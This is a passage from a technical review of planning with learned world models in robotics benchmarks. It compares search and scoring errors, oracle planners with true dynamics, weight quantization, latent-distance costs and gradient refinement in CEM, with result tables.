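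However, 18 of the 19 PushT failures were search errors, and none of the 67 Metaworld failures was. The PushT planner optimized too little, since its model scored a working plan better than the one it chose, whereas the Metaworld planner optimized the wrong quantity. More search has a reasonable chance of increasing real optimization only for PushT, and the two cases can't be distinguished by the regret or the share.

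The cause of failure can also change within one environment. With DINO-WM on PushT, scoring errors accounted for 3 of 20 failures at the usual distance and 13 of 25 at the longer one, probably because prediction errors accumulate over a longer plan.

### Four times as many plans

If the diagnosis is right, a larger search should reduce real cost on PushT but mostly predicted cost on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues tested this by scoring 1,200 plans per round instead of 300. For each task, they recorded how much the predicted and real costs of CEM's lowest-cost final candidate changed and computed the rank correlation between the two changes. Before measuring any real costs, they predicted a correlation above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

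| | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the changes | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 0.67 | −0.04 to 0.50 | −0.36 to 0.13 | −0.26 to 0.19 |
| Median predicted cost | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.345 → 0.335 |
| Median real cost | 0.170 → 0.126 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 0.628 → 0.667 | 0.664 → 0.664 |
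| Tasks solved | 62 → 70 of 96 | 68 → 70 of 96 | 45 → 43 of 112 | 27 → 34 of 112 |

All four correlations came out as predicted. The difference between the environments is clear for DINO-WM, but for JEPA-WM it could be due to chance. The success counts fit the predictions less well. The largest relative gain was on Metaworld with JEPA-WM, where the diagnosis gave no reason to expect one. That gain consists of 15 tasks won and 8 lost, which could also be due to chance. In 9 of the 15 wins, the hand or object ended within half a centimetre of the success threshold.

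Giving CEM four times as many samples fixed 16 of the 52 PushT failures labeled as search errors and 3 of the 10 labeled as scoring errors, about 30% of each. The labels therefore did not predict which individual failures a larger search would fix. After a search error, CEM may still miss the better plan even with the extra samples.

A larger CEM search also samples different regions, so Jia and colleagues ran a second analysis that changed only the number of candidates. They took 30 recorded sequences for each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, executed them all, and let DINO-WM choose from random subsets. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

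| Plans to choose from | Lowest predicted cost | Lowest real cost | Any plan in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 54% | 68% | 77% |
| 30 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Relative to a random pick, choosing plans with the model obtained 28% of the attainable successes with 5 plans and 10% with 30 (the author's arithmetic). The average real cost of the chosen plan fell from 0.65 with one plan to 0.51 with 30, while the regret in real cost rose from 0.07 with two plans to 0.30 with 30. The earlier calculation with normally distributed values showed the same pattern.

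Having more plans to choose from helped where the model ranked plans well. In the third of tasks where its ranking was best, success rose from 47% with one plan to 63% with 30, while in the worst third it fell from 42% to 32%. On PushT, choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost from 900 CEM candidates solved 69% of the tasks, close to the 73% in which at least one candidate succeeded.

On Metaworld, executing the average of the 30 retrieved sequences, without using the model, solved 127 of the 168 tasks, compared with 84 when DINO-WM chose one of the sequences. This result depends on good retrieval: Jia and colleagues looked up sequences by the hand's start and goal positions, and when they used only the start position, the average solved 13.

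### Degrading only the model

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways besides the accuracy of the model. To isolate the model's effect, Jia and colleagues kept PushT, its planner, the image encoder and the cost function the same and quantized the predictor, rounding its weights to a small number of possible values. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take at most 16 values. These bits measure numerical precision and are unrelated to bits of selection.

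The results on 96 new PushT episodes are:

| Precision | DINO-WM: solved | Search errors | Scoring errors | JEPA-WM: solved | Search errors | Scoring errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55 | 29 | 12 | 57 | 35 | 4 |
| 6 bits | 34 | 25 | 37 | 59 | 32 | 5 |
| 5 bits | 24 | 19 | 53 | 52 | 35 | 9 |
| 4 bits | 8 | 6 | 82 | 33 | 22 | 41 |

At 3 bits, CEM solved none of the development tasks with either model, and every failure was a scoring error. With DINO-WM, the regret in success rises from 43 points at full precision to 92 at 4 bits, while the part due to search errors falls from 30 points to 6. An engineer who saw only the growing regret might enlarge the search, even though this is less likely to help at 4 bits than at full precision.

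Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar limit on what extra search can repair. In *An Empirical Study of World Model Quantization*, they rounded the weights of DINO-WM's encoder as well as its predictor. On Wall, their best 4-bit model solved 20% of the tasks at first and 94% after 50 planning iterations, as many as the unrounded model. None of their 3-bit models solved more than 14%.

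The precision at which planning breaks down varies between studies. *Where Bits Matter in World Model Planning* (2026) reports that DINO-WM is mostly safe at 6 bits, whereas Jia and colleagues' DINO-WM planner had already lost more than a third of its successes at that precision.

*Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (Song and Lee, 2026) offers an explanation for why rounding does so much damage. Rounding to the nearest value gives the same error every time the model scores the same plan. A plan whose score the error inflates therefore keeps its advantage from one iteration to the next, and the search drifts towards such plans. If the model instead rounds up or down at random, with a fresh draw each time, a plan that scores too well in one iteration will probably lose that advantage in the next.

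Song and Lee tested this mainly on TD-MPC2, a world model that plans with MPPI, by rounding the intermediate values in its network rather than its weights. On a Metaworld pick-and-place task at 3 bits, random rounding had a larger one-step prediction error than ordinary rounding (0.39 against 0.22) but lowered success by only 8 points instead of 38. The advantage depended on repeated search. With one round of MPPI, random rounding was no better, but with 12 rounds, success fell by 0% to 11% with random rounding and by 43% to 47% with ordinary rounding.

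Keeping the same random draw for a whole planning step or episode restored 70% to 130% of the drift in three TD-MPC2 tasks. This is good evidence that the search exploits persistent errors, which average prediction error doesn't measure. The explanation may not fully apply to DINO-WM, because a fixed random draw did not restore the drift on PushT.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The labels depend on the reference plan, though not very strongly in these tests. When Jia and colleagues used other successful plans as references, the label stayed the same for all 20 failures in the first set of PushT tasks, 49 of the 50 failures on Metaworld, and 170 of the 187 failures with the quantized models.

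Whether a failure is labeled a search error or a scoring error also depends on which candidates the experimenter records. On Wall, Jia and colleagues kept only the last round of the search. An earlier candidate could have scored better than the known solution, which would change the label from search error to scoring error. On the 96 official PushT episodes, comparing the known solution with the last round gave the same labels as comparing it with all 9,000 candidates.

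It is less clear that the diagnosis leads to better decisions. Jia and colleagues used it to choose between two remedies for the PushT planner at each level of precision. One starts CEM's search from recorded sequences, and the other executes the average of the 30 closest sequences without using the model. Choosing by how often CEM failed because of scoring errors solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 517 for always using the first remedy and 530 for the second. But comparing the success rates of CEM and the averaged plans on development tasks gives the same choice at every level. The diagnosis explains why the better remedy changes, but it isn't needed just to choose one.

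The labels are somewhat informative about individual failures. For 188 failures, only one of the two remedies worked, and the label matched that remedy in 151 cases, compared with about 136 expected if the labels were shuffled within each level of precision. The advantage over shuffled labels was clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

The evidence for search errors comes from PushT and Wall, two simple tasks on a flat surface, so it may not extend to robot arms. The test also requires a known solution that fits within the planner's horizon. Metaworld's official goals are 100 commands away and the plans cover only 30, so Jia and colleagues had to build shorter tasks for their diagnosis.

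## Replacing the learned model with the simulator

A known solution can show that a working plan would have scored better under the model, but not how often the planner would succeed if its predictions were right. An experimenter with a simulator can measure this directly by keeping the search and the cost function the same, but running each candidate plan in the simulator instead of predicting its outcome. Predicted cost then equals real cost, so prediction errors can't explain any remaining failures. The result is an oracle planner, which differs from the original only in using the true dynamics.

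*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned model with a second simulator, into which it copies the current state of the episode. The second simulator executes the candidate's commands and renders the final image, which the learned model's encoder turns into a latent state for the planner to score. A single search takes 9,000 such runs, so the paper tests this simulator oracle on only 100 start-goal pairs per setting.

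Copying the state can also fail. In PushT, resetting the positions doesn't restore the physics engine's internal state, so You and colleagues replay the episode from the start to the current moment for every candidate. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves PushT out of its oracle test because its workaround for the same problem changed the physics and cut the ordinary planner's success from 94% to 30%.

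### MuZero and the perfect simulator

The comparison between planning with a learned model and planning with a simulator is older than latent planners for robots. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plays games by searching through a learned model. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searches with a perfect simulator of the rules. According to DeepMind (2020), MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

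The 2019 paper also compared MuZero and AlphaZero in Go at increasing search times. Both had trained with searches of 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds. MuZero was stronger from 0.1 to about 20 seconds per move, and AlphaZero was stronger from there to 50 seconds. MuZero therefore stayed ahead with its learned model in searches up to about 200 times longer than those in its training. Measured in playing strength, its regret against the perfect simulator was negative for most search times and positive only for the longest. Very long searches may reach positions that the model predicts badly, since its training covered only five steps at a time. But MuZero's network was also smaller than AlphaZero's (16 blocks of layers against 20), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned dynamics.

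Both programs judge positions with a network trained to predict who will win. A latent planner can judge states only by their distance to a goal image, which may be a much worse guide. If it is, exact predictions help less.

### The IMWM test

Gao and colleagues ran the oracle on LeWM with the standard CEM search of 9,000 plans. The agent replanned during the episode, and each task had 600 episodes:

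| Task | Learned model | True dynamics | IMWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

IMWM, the paper's own planner, keeps the learned predictor but starts the search from a recorded action sequence with a similar start and goal. It also adds a second score from a network that has learned which actions fit a given start and goal. Its predictions were less accurate than the oracle's, but its success rate was 14 points higher on TwoRoom and 18 points higher on Cube.

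On TwoRoom, the oracle solved 13 fewer episodes out of 600 than the learned model. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the safer conclusion is that exact predictions didn't help there. On Cube, they removed almost a third of the failures, though Gao and colleagues call the gain modest.

Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the search not finding good plans. They recorded CEM's candidates at two planning points in every episode. In 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes and 127 of the 139 failed Cube episodes, no candidate reached the goal at either point. When some candidates reached it, the lowest-cost candidate was nearly always one of them (99.6% of the time on TwoRoom and 95.6% on Cube), so they conclude that the latent distance ranks plans well.

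The ranking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the populations with any successful candidates, about 93% to 95% of candidates succeeded. A random pick would have done nearly as well. As in Zhang and Li's pools after a full search, nearly all candidates in a population succeeded or failed together. These populations don't show why the search ended up where it did.

Gao and colleagues also prove that a search can fail with a perfect model. Let a plan be a point in an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the successful plans be those within a distance ε of a randomly placed point. The cost is zero for successful plans and the same positive number for all others. If the planner scores n plans and then executes one, the probability that any of them is successful is at most

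(n + 1) · c_m · ε^m

where c_m is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1. With 9,000 plans, ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 in a million. A better predictor can't raise the bound, because the cost is already perfect.

However, this cost is constant everywhere outside the target, so the search can't use it to rank plans that miss it. Latent distance varies from plan to plan, and CEM favors plans that reduce it. Whether those plans reach the goal depends on both the latent distance and the search.

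Two more of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the search didn't fall short simply for lack of samples. Doubling the search from 30 to 60 rounds left success at 90% on one set of 50 TwoRoom episodes and raised it only from 66% to 68% on one Cube set. Starting the search from a recorded sequence, while keeping the learned model and the ordinary cost, raised success to 98% on TwoRoom and 88% on Cube, so the planner could use its model well enough once the search began in the right region.

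### Targets beyond the end of the plan

Latent planners often plan only a short way ahead and rely on replanning for the rest of the task. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this on 16 Metaworld tasks, with 20 episodes per task. Plans covered five control steps of two commands each, and the agent replanned after every control step. The target was a state from an expert demonstration, either 5 or 20 control steps ahead of the agent, and it moved forward as the agent progressed. The learned model used a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 video encoder.

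| Distance of the target | Learned model | Real simulator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| 20 steps | 40% | 41% | 1 point |

At 20 steps the learned model has almost no regret, even though both planners fail in about six episodes out of ten. Switching to the simulator changed the scoring as well as the predictions. The simulator scored plans by the true positions of the hand and object and the opening of the gripper, whereas the learned model used latent distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact dynamics. It does show that a five-step plan often fails when the target is distant, even with exact predictions and positions.

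Scoring plans by their final distance from the target works only if good plans end nearer to it than bad ones. They do when the plan is long enough to reach the target. A shorter plan may have to begin with a detour, such as moving the gripper into position to grasp an object, and the right plan then ends farther from the target than a useless one. The planner rejects the right plan, and replanning from almost the same position leads to the same choice.

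A distant target also gives short plans similar scores. On one task, Alrasheed and colleagues found that the best score among random plans was 40% lower than the average when the target was 5 steps ahead, but only 3% lower when it was 20 steps ahead. When scores are this close, small errors can easily change which plan ranks first.

Alrasheed and colleagues use a model's "plannable range" to measure how far it can guide the choice of actions. From a point in an expert demonstration, they use the model to score the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives, then count the alternatives that score better than the expert. The plannable range is the largest tested target distance at which, on average, no more than 10% of alternatives do so. At that threshold, the expert's actions have roughly 3.3 bits of selection on predicted cost, with random actions as the base distribution.

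With five-step plans, the range was between 5 and 10 steps for all five encoders tested, while the demonstrations took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters forecast better but had the same range. With the target 20 steps ahead, an average of 33% of the random alternatives beat the expert, or about 1.6 bits. On a drawer-closing task, 75% did, so the score favoured the wrong actions. When the model instead predicted 20 steps ahead, no random alternative beat the expert at that distance in any test.

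Longer plans also help when the agent acts. On eight of the tasks, again with the target 20 steps ahead, the results were:

| Plan length | Plans per round | Learned model | Real simulator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100 | 17% | 4% | −13 points |
| 20 steps | 25 | 29% | 46% | 17 points |
| 20 steps | 100 | 37% | 55% | 18 points |

Both planners improve as plans get longer, but the learned model's regret rises from −13 to 17 points because the planner using the simulator improves more. Someone tracking only regret would wrongly conclude that longer plans had harmed the planner using the learned model. The middle row takes no more computation than the first, because the planner scores a quarter as many plans, each four times as long.

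The negative regret in the first row deserves some caution because 20 of the 27 episodes the learned model solved were on a single drawer-opening task. The eight tasks also seem unusually hard for the simulator planner, which solved about 78% of episodes on the other eight if the figures from the two tests are comparable.

### A distance that follows the latent states

In the IMWM test, either the search or the latent distance could have caused the failures, and a different distance can help tell them apart. You and colleagues propose one that needs no further training of the world model. They suspect that latent states lie on a curved surface, like points on a rolled-up sheet of paper. Two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper. Their method estimates the distance along the surface:

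1. Encode 5,000 random images from the training data.
2. Connect two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and give the connection a length equal to their latent distance.
3. Attach the goal and a plan's predicted end state to nearby images, and use the shortest path between them as the plan's cost. If the two are close enough, use their direct distance.

They tested this graph distance on LeWM with the standard search and 25-command plans. The goals were between 25 and 100 commands away in the recordings. The figures are success rates in per cent:

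| Task | Commands to the goal | Ordinary distance, learned model | Ordinary distance, true dynamics | Graph distance, learned model | Graph distance, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| TwoRoom | 50 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube | 25 | 44 | 56 | 59 | 76 |
| Cube | 50 | 44 | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Cube | 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
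| PushT | 25 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 95 |
| PushT | 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 |
| PushT | 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

On TwoRoom, using the simulator's exact predictions lowered success at every goal distance under the ordinary cost, but with the graph distance the planner solved every pair. Among the pairs with the nearest goals, the simulator oracle failed on 16, and the learned model solved 11 of those. In all 11, the oracle's agent stopped beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the target. From there, the true latent distance rises on the way to the target and falls only near it, so a planner with exact predictions stays where it is. Errors in the learned model probably made moving forward appear to lower the cost, and the agent got through by luck.

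The size of this effect is uncertain. The oracle solved three pairs that the learned model failed, and a split of 11 to 3 could be chance. Still, success fell at all three distances, and Gao and colleagues' larger test gave a result in the same direction.

With 9,000 plans, the oracle got stuck under the ordinary distance but solved all of TwoRoom under the graph distance. So when no candidate reaches the goal, the cost may have led CEM elsewhere. For the nearest goals, which a 25-command plan can reach, the known-solution test would still classify this failure as a search error because it can't detect a bad distance.

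For more distant goals, even an exhaustive search over 25 commands wouldn't be enough. It would find the reachable place with the lowest latent distance, which may be a far corner of the wrong room. In one map of the cost over the whole of TwoRoom, You and colleagues found that the rank correlation between latent distance and the length of the route was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. With the learned model, giving CEM four times as many candidates raised success at the longest distances by at most 3.2 points on any task.

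The graph needs enough images to avoid false shortcuts. With 2,500 images instead of 5,000, one connection crossed the wall in TwoRoom, and success on the most distant goals fell from 96% to 73%, though the smaller graph also differed in other ways. Better distances don't fix every failure. On Cube and PushT, the planner still failed often with exact predictions, perhaps because the encoder gives similar representations to a gripper that holds the cube and one that just misses it.

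*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reaches a similar conclusion about TwoRoom without an oracle, by keeping the learned model and changing only the cost. In its LeWM reproduction, latent distance to the goal rises with actual distance only up to about 80 units, and falls beyond about 120. At that range a planner can lower its cost by moving away from the goal, and in 26 of 37 failures on distant goals the agent ended farther away than it began. Singh trained a small network to estimate the number of time steps between two latent states and used that estimate as the cost. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%, so a perfect predictor could have added at most two percentage points under the new cost.

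A cost based on positions decoded from the latent states reached 88%. It tracks straight-line distance more accurately than the time estimate does, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.82, but it does not account for the wall. The time estimate is 24% higher for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for points the same distance apart in one room. For planning, travel time matters more than distance to the target.

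The time estimate is the better cost, but it needs more accurate predictions. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, which predict less accurately, decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but the time estimate reached only 34%. The network that estimates time learned from encoded images but has to score predicted states, which can differ from them. Training it on predicted states as well reduced the problem but didn't remove it. These results come from one environment, with 50 episodes per test.

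### A ladder of oracles

These experiments suggest three oracle planners, each with one more advantage than the last. The first knows the true dynamics, the second also has a better score, and the third can also search without limit. Nobody can run an unlimited search, but the recordings from You and colleagues show roughly what it would achieve. Each start and goal come from the same recorded episode, and the agent may use twice as many commands as the recording needed. A search over whole episodes that uses the success test as its score should therefore solve almost every start-goal pair.

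The table gives the regret of the ordinary planner, which uses the learned model and the ordinary distance, against each oracle. The figures are in percentage points of success and come from the author's arithmetic on You and colleagues' results:

| Task | Commands to the goal | True dynamics | Also a better score | Also unlimited search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| TwoRoom | 50 | −7 | 35 | 35 |
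| TwoRoom | 75 | −5 | 76 | 76 |
| Cube | 25 | 12 | 32 | 56 |
| Cube | 50 | 8 | 27 | 56 |
| Cube | 100 | 7 | 43 | 69 |
| PushT | 25 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| PushT | 50 | 15 | 41 | 57 |
| PushT | 100 | −1 | 22 | 86 |

On the most distant PushT goals, the planner does slightly better than the simulator oracle but still fails 86% of the time. On TwoRoom, the planner already solves every pair when given the true dynamics and the graph distance, so unlimited search adds nothing.

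Regret is guaranteed to be zero or more only if the oracle's plan is the best one by the same measure that regret uses. The simulator oracle runs a limited search for low latent distance over only part of the episode, while the regret in the table counts solved episodes, so a planner with worse information can solve more of them. On TwoRoom, the oracle reaches fewer targets than the learned model, even though it probably has more bits of selection on real cost because it selects for real cost directly.

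Whether exact dynamics help in a given decision depends on how the plans rank by real cost. *PhyLatent* (2026) describes a case in which exact dynamics would have helped. The model predicted a cost of 2.9 for the original plan and 55 for an alternative from the same search, but the real costs were 227 and 81. When both were executed from the same state, the alternative succeeded after 22 steps and the original plan failed. Exact dynamics would not help beside the doorway in TwoRoom, because the plan that stays put has the lower real cost.

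The gains from true dynamics and from the better score depend on which the planner gets first. On the most distant TwoRoom goals, adding true dynamics first lowers success by 5 points, and the better score then raises it by 81. In the opposite order, the better score adds 70 points and true dynamics add 6. The number of failures attributed to prediction errors therefore depends on the score, which has to be reported with it. These differences also reflect changes in which plans the search tries, unlike the selection and objective parts of regret, which are measured within a fixed pool.

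The choice of oracle affects the share of attainable value just as much. Alrasheed and colleagues had π₀, a policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions, propose eight action sequences at each step. On seven tasks where the policy often failed, it solved 30 of 140 episodes by itself, 67 when the learned model chose among its proposals, and 75 when the simulator chose. The learned model's choices therefore achieved 82% of the simulator's improvement over the policy alone. A scripted expert could solve all 140 episodes, and with that expert as the oracle, the share is 34%.

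## Gradient steps against extra samples in TD-MPC2

The oracle planners in the previous section need a simulator, but a robot deciding on its next movement usually has only its learned model. With more computing time, it can look for a plan with a lower predicted cost by sampling more plans or by improving the best ones with gradient steps. Both methods reduce search error but can't correct scoring error. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) compared them at equal budgets on 52 trained TD-MPC2 models.

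The models cover 32 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies such as a humanoid, a dog and a fish earn rewards for moving in a prescribed way. TD-MPC2 has no goal image. It predicts the reward r̂ for each action and the long-run value Q̂ of the state in which the plan ends. For plans of three actions, the predicted cost is

C(a) = −(r̂₁ + 0.99 r̂₂ + 0.99² r̂₃ + 0.99³ Q̂)

The real result is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is at most 1,000. The agent replans after every action.

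### Eight refined plans or 56 extra ones

Cai and colleagues replaced TD-MPC2's usual MPPI search with CEM and added gradient steps to it:

1. Take the plan that TD-MPC2's own policy network proposes as the mean of the first Gaussian.
2. Draw 192 plans and compute their predicted costs.
3. Copy the eight cheapest plans and move each copy two steps down the slope of the predicted cost. All steps have the same length unless they hit an action limit.
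4. Score the refined copies and add them to the 192 originals.
5. Fit the next Gaussian to the 32 cheapest of these 200 plans.
6. Repeat from step 2, for four rounds in total, and execute the first action of the cheapest plan from any round.

To compare gradients with samples, Cai and colleagues count one predicted rollout as one unit and one gradient evaluation as three, because the backward pass counts as two. Refining a plan takes seven units, six for two gradient evaluations and one for the final score. A round with 192 random samples and eight refined plans therefore takes 192 + 8 × 7 = 248 units, and four rounds plus the score of the initial plan take 993. The competing planner, CEM with 248 samples per round, also takes 993 units. The comparison tests whether eight refined plans per round help more than 56 extra random ones.

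Planning with refinement takes longer than planning without it, even when both use the same number of units. On one GPU, a decision takes 41 ms with refinement and 8 ms without, because gradient steps have to run one after another, while the GPU scores all the samples of a round at once. With 32 episodes in parallel, refinement takes only about 1.6 times as long. Refinement also had an advantage in tuning. Cai and colleagues chose each planner's initial sampling width from six values, but for refinement they also chose among five step lengths, for a total of 30 combinations.

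### Large gains on a few models

Cai and colleagues also measured how much refinement lowers predicted cost. They ran both planners eight times from each of 320 saved states and called the average difference the model gain:

model gain = average of [C(a_CEM) − C(a_refined)]

Model gain is CEM's regret in predicted cost relative to the refined planner. For this measurement, CEM drew 256 samples per round, which gave it a slightly larger budget than refinement. Model gain can miss search error because both planners may overlook the same better plan.

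Ten of the 52 models had a model gain above 0.1, a threshold that Cai and colleagues chose after seeing results for the first 28. On these ten, refinement raised the return by 67.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from 31.9 to 103.6. On the other 42, the average change was 0.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 3.4. The table shows seven of the models:

| Task and training run | Numbers in a plan | Model gain | Return with CEM | Return with refinement |
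|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog run, 2 | 114 | 0.58 | 599 | 762 |
| Dog run, 3 | 114 | 0.57 | 830 | 865 |
| Humanoid run, 1 | 63 | 0.52 | 490 | 616 |
| Fish swim, 1 | 15 | 0.14 | 822 | 822 |
| Dog stand, 1 | 114 | 0.04 | 929 | 915 |
| Hopper hop, 3 | 12 | 0.04 | 456 | 415 |
| Cheetah run backwards, 1 | 18 | 0.03 | 755 | 772 |

For the ten models with high model gain, refinement raised the average return from 726 to 794. No planner can exceed 1,000, so this is at least a quarter of the possible improvement over CEM (the author's arithmetic). Nine of the ten are humanoid or dog models, which also have the longest plans, so it's unclear whether the gain comes from the number of dimensions or from something else about these bodies. The gain also depended on tuning. When refinement used the sampling width tuned for plain CEM, the average gain was 44.9 points, and on the humanoid standing task it lost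 107 points instead of gaining 60.

### Predicted cost as a proxy for the return

With its initial settings, refinement lowered predicted cost on 51 of the 52 models. In the final comparison, the return still fell by at least 0.1 points on 14 of them, though most of these losses could be due to chance. The size of the improvement in the model is also a poor guide to its size in the simulator. The two dog models at the top of the table have almost the same model gain, but refinement raised the return nearly five times as much on one as on the other.

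Cai and colleagues tested whether model gain could predict where refinement is worthwhile. On the first 28 models, model gain had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in return. They then fixed their predictions and evaluated 24 new models. The correlation on these was 0.16, indistinguishable from zero.

A cruder rule, a threshold on model gain, did slightly better on the new models. It predicted an improvement of more than 10 points whenever model gain exceeded 0.1, and was right for 22 of the 24 models. Predicting no such improvement for any model would have been right for 20. The two planners got almost the same return on many of the new models, so the order of the improvements was probably mostly noise. That may be why the ranking failed and the threshold partly worked.

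In the final comparison of all 52 models, the correlation was 0.51, but it fell to 0.24 after Cai and colleagues controlled for the number of dimensions. Model gain may therefore mainly distinguish the humanoid and dog tasks from the others.

Better optimization of the model's objective seems necessary for these gains but not sufficient. If CEM already finds a plan with nearly the lowest predicted cost, gradient steps can improve it only slightly. On a simple balancing task, both planners already achieve the maximum return of 1,000, so better optimization can't raise it. Stronger optimization did no harm on average, unlike the longer searches on Wall, but one can't calculate the expected gain in return from the drop in predicted cost.

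Gradient steps can improve candidate plans in the simulator without much improving the action the planner executes. On hopper hop, Cai and colleagues executed candidates refined by gradient steps in the simulator, then let the policy network continue for 100 decisions. These candidates earned 0.84 points more discounted return than candidates improved by random local search with the same step length. But the first action of the plan finally chosen was worth only 0.005 more than CEM's, an estimate that relies partly on the learned value. On humanoid run, the candidates' advantage was smaller (0.33), but the chosen action was worth 0.066 more than CEM's.

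A gradient step can also make a plan worse without exploiting any model error. On the humanoid, steps of length 0.02 improved predicted cost by 0.40, while steps of length 0.05 worsened it by 0.13 because they overshot the minimum.

The refined plans may not have to guide later sampling. When Cai and colleagues ran CEM first and used the same gradient budget only at the end, the actions chosen for the dog were slightly better than with refinement in every round. There was no clear difference on the humanoid.

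### Replacing one set of elites

Model gain does not measure scoring error, because the same model scores both plans. TD-MPC2's models for walker walk and cheetah run have model gains below 0.05, so gradient steps barely improve the plans' scores on these tasks. Cai and colleagues showed in a separate experiment on the same tasks, with different models and costs, that a better ranking can still help.

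They used six independently trained models per task, for 12 cases, and ran CEM from four saved states in each. The models came from Dreamer, a method that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. Cai and colleagues froze its representation and fitted a separate predictor on top. The experiment changed a single decision:

1. Draw 256 plans of 15 actions, and execute them all from the same saved state.
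2. In one branch, fit the next Gaussian to the 32 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
3. In the other branch, fit it to the 32 plans with the lowest real cost.
4. Continue both branches for three more rounds with the same learned model and matched random numbers.
5. Execute the plan that each branch finally chooses.

The second branch chose a plan with a lower real cost in all 12 cases. The average reduction was 0.33 on Walker and 0.77 on Cheetah, where 1 is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real cost in the first round. Six of the cases were held out when Cai and colleagues chose which predictor to test, so that choice doesn't explain the result. In several of these six, the second branch was behind after the next round but later overtook the first.

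An early ranking mistake matters because CEM uses its elites to decide where to sample next. Suppose a plan is good only if one of its numbers exceeds 2, and CEM first samples that number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one plan in 44 is then good. If the model wrongly ranks plans with negative values higher, the elites might have a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the next round, only about one plan in 800 billion is good. Even if the model would rank such a plan first, CEM will almost certainly never sample one.

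A scoring error in one round has thus caused a search error in the next. This complicates the known-solution test of Jia and colleagues, because a failure that the test correctly labels a search error may have begun with a bad ranking in the first round. Drawing more samples in every round might not help, because the planner would still use the same model to choose the elites.

The size of the effect may not carry over to better models. Across the four predictors that Cai and colleagues examined, the model put two plans in the right order 50% of the time on Walker and 52% on Cheetah by the last round, while guessing would get 50%. Replacing the elites chosen by such a weak model could therefore improve the results a lot. The experiment also doesn't show how much of this improvement gradient steps could recover, since these steps follow the same predicted cost that chose the wrong elites.

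### How many bits is a gradient step worth?

A gradient planner has no sampling distribution of its own, so measuring its bits of selection requires an external one, such as CEM's first Gaussian. Some gradient planners draw their starting plan from a Gaussian, but Fu and Ning's always starts with every command set to zero.

The answer can be enormous even for a short search. Let the predicted cost be the sum of the squares of 50 numbers, start from a typical random plan, and choose a step size at which each step halves every number. By the author's arithmetic, with a standard Gaussian as the base, the plan gains bits as follows:

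| Gradient steps | Predicted cost | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 26 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 118 |

One gradient step, which Cai and colleagues count as three rollouts, reaches a plan that only one random plan in about 77 million (26 bits) would match. The best of 9,000 random plans averages 14 bits. The plan reached after three steps is too rare to find by random sampling in practice, and multilevel splitting would need about 35 levels to estimate how rare it is.

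These numbers mostly reflect the shape of the cost. Here the slope points at the minimum, and 50 small improvements combine into a plan that random sampling would very rarely produce. On a cost with a wall in the way, the same three gradient steps might achieve almost nothing. The bits also measure only predicted cost, which gradient steps can lower as easily by exploiting model errors as by making real improvements. Measuring bits on real cost avoids this second problem.

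### Gradient and sampling planners on the same model

There are reasons to expect that either gradient-based or sampling-based planners may perform better. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) chose CEM for planning in latent space because gradients can be noisy and sensitive to model errors, and random search escapes local minima more easily. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) points out that sampling gets worse as plans get longer and actions have more components. Tests on LeWM show that the budget and settings can matter more than the type of planner.

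Nguyen and colleagues found the most one-sided result. They gave CEM, MPPI and iCEM, a variant of CEM with smoother samples and reused elites, 9,000 rollouts each. Their gradient planner made 30 plain gradient steps on two plans, which amounts to 180 units in Cai and colleagues' accounting. The success rates on 200 episodes, averaged over three runs, were:

| Task | CEM | iCEM | MPPI | Gradient |
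|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 84% | 88% | 66% | 30% |
| PushT | 83% | 80% | 61% | 3% |
| Cube | 67% | 71% | 49% | 32% |
| Reacher | 70% | 70% | 46% | 7% |

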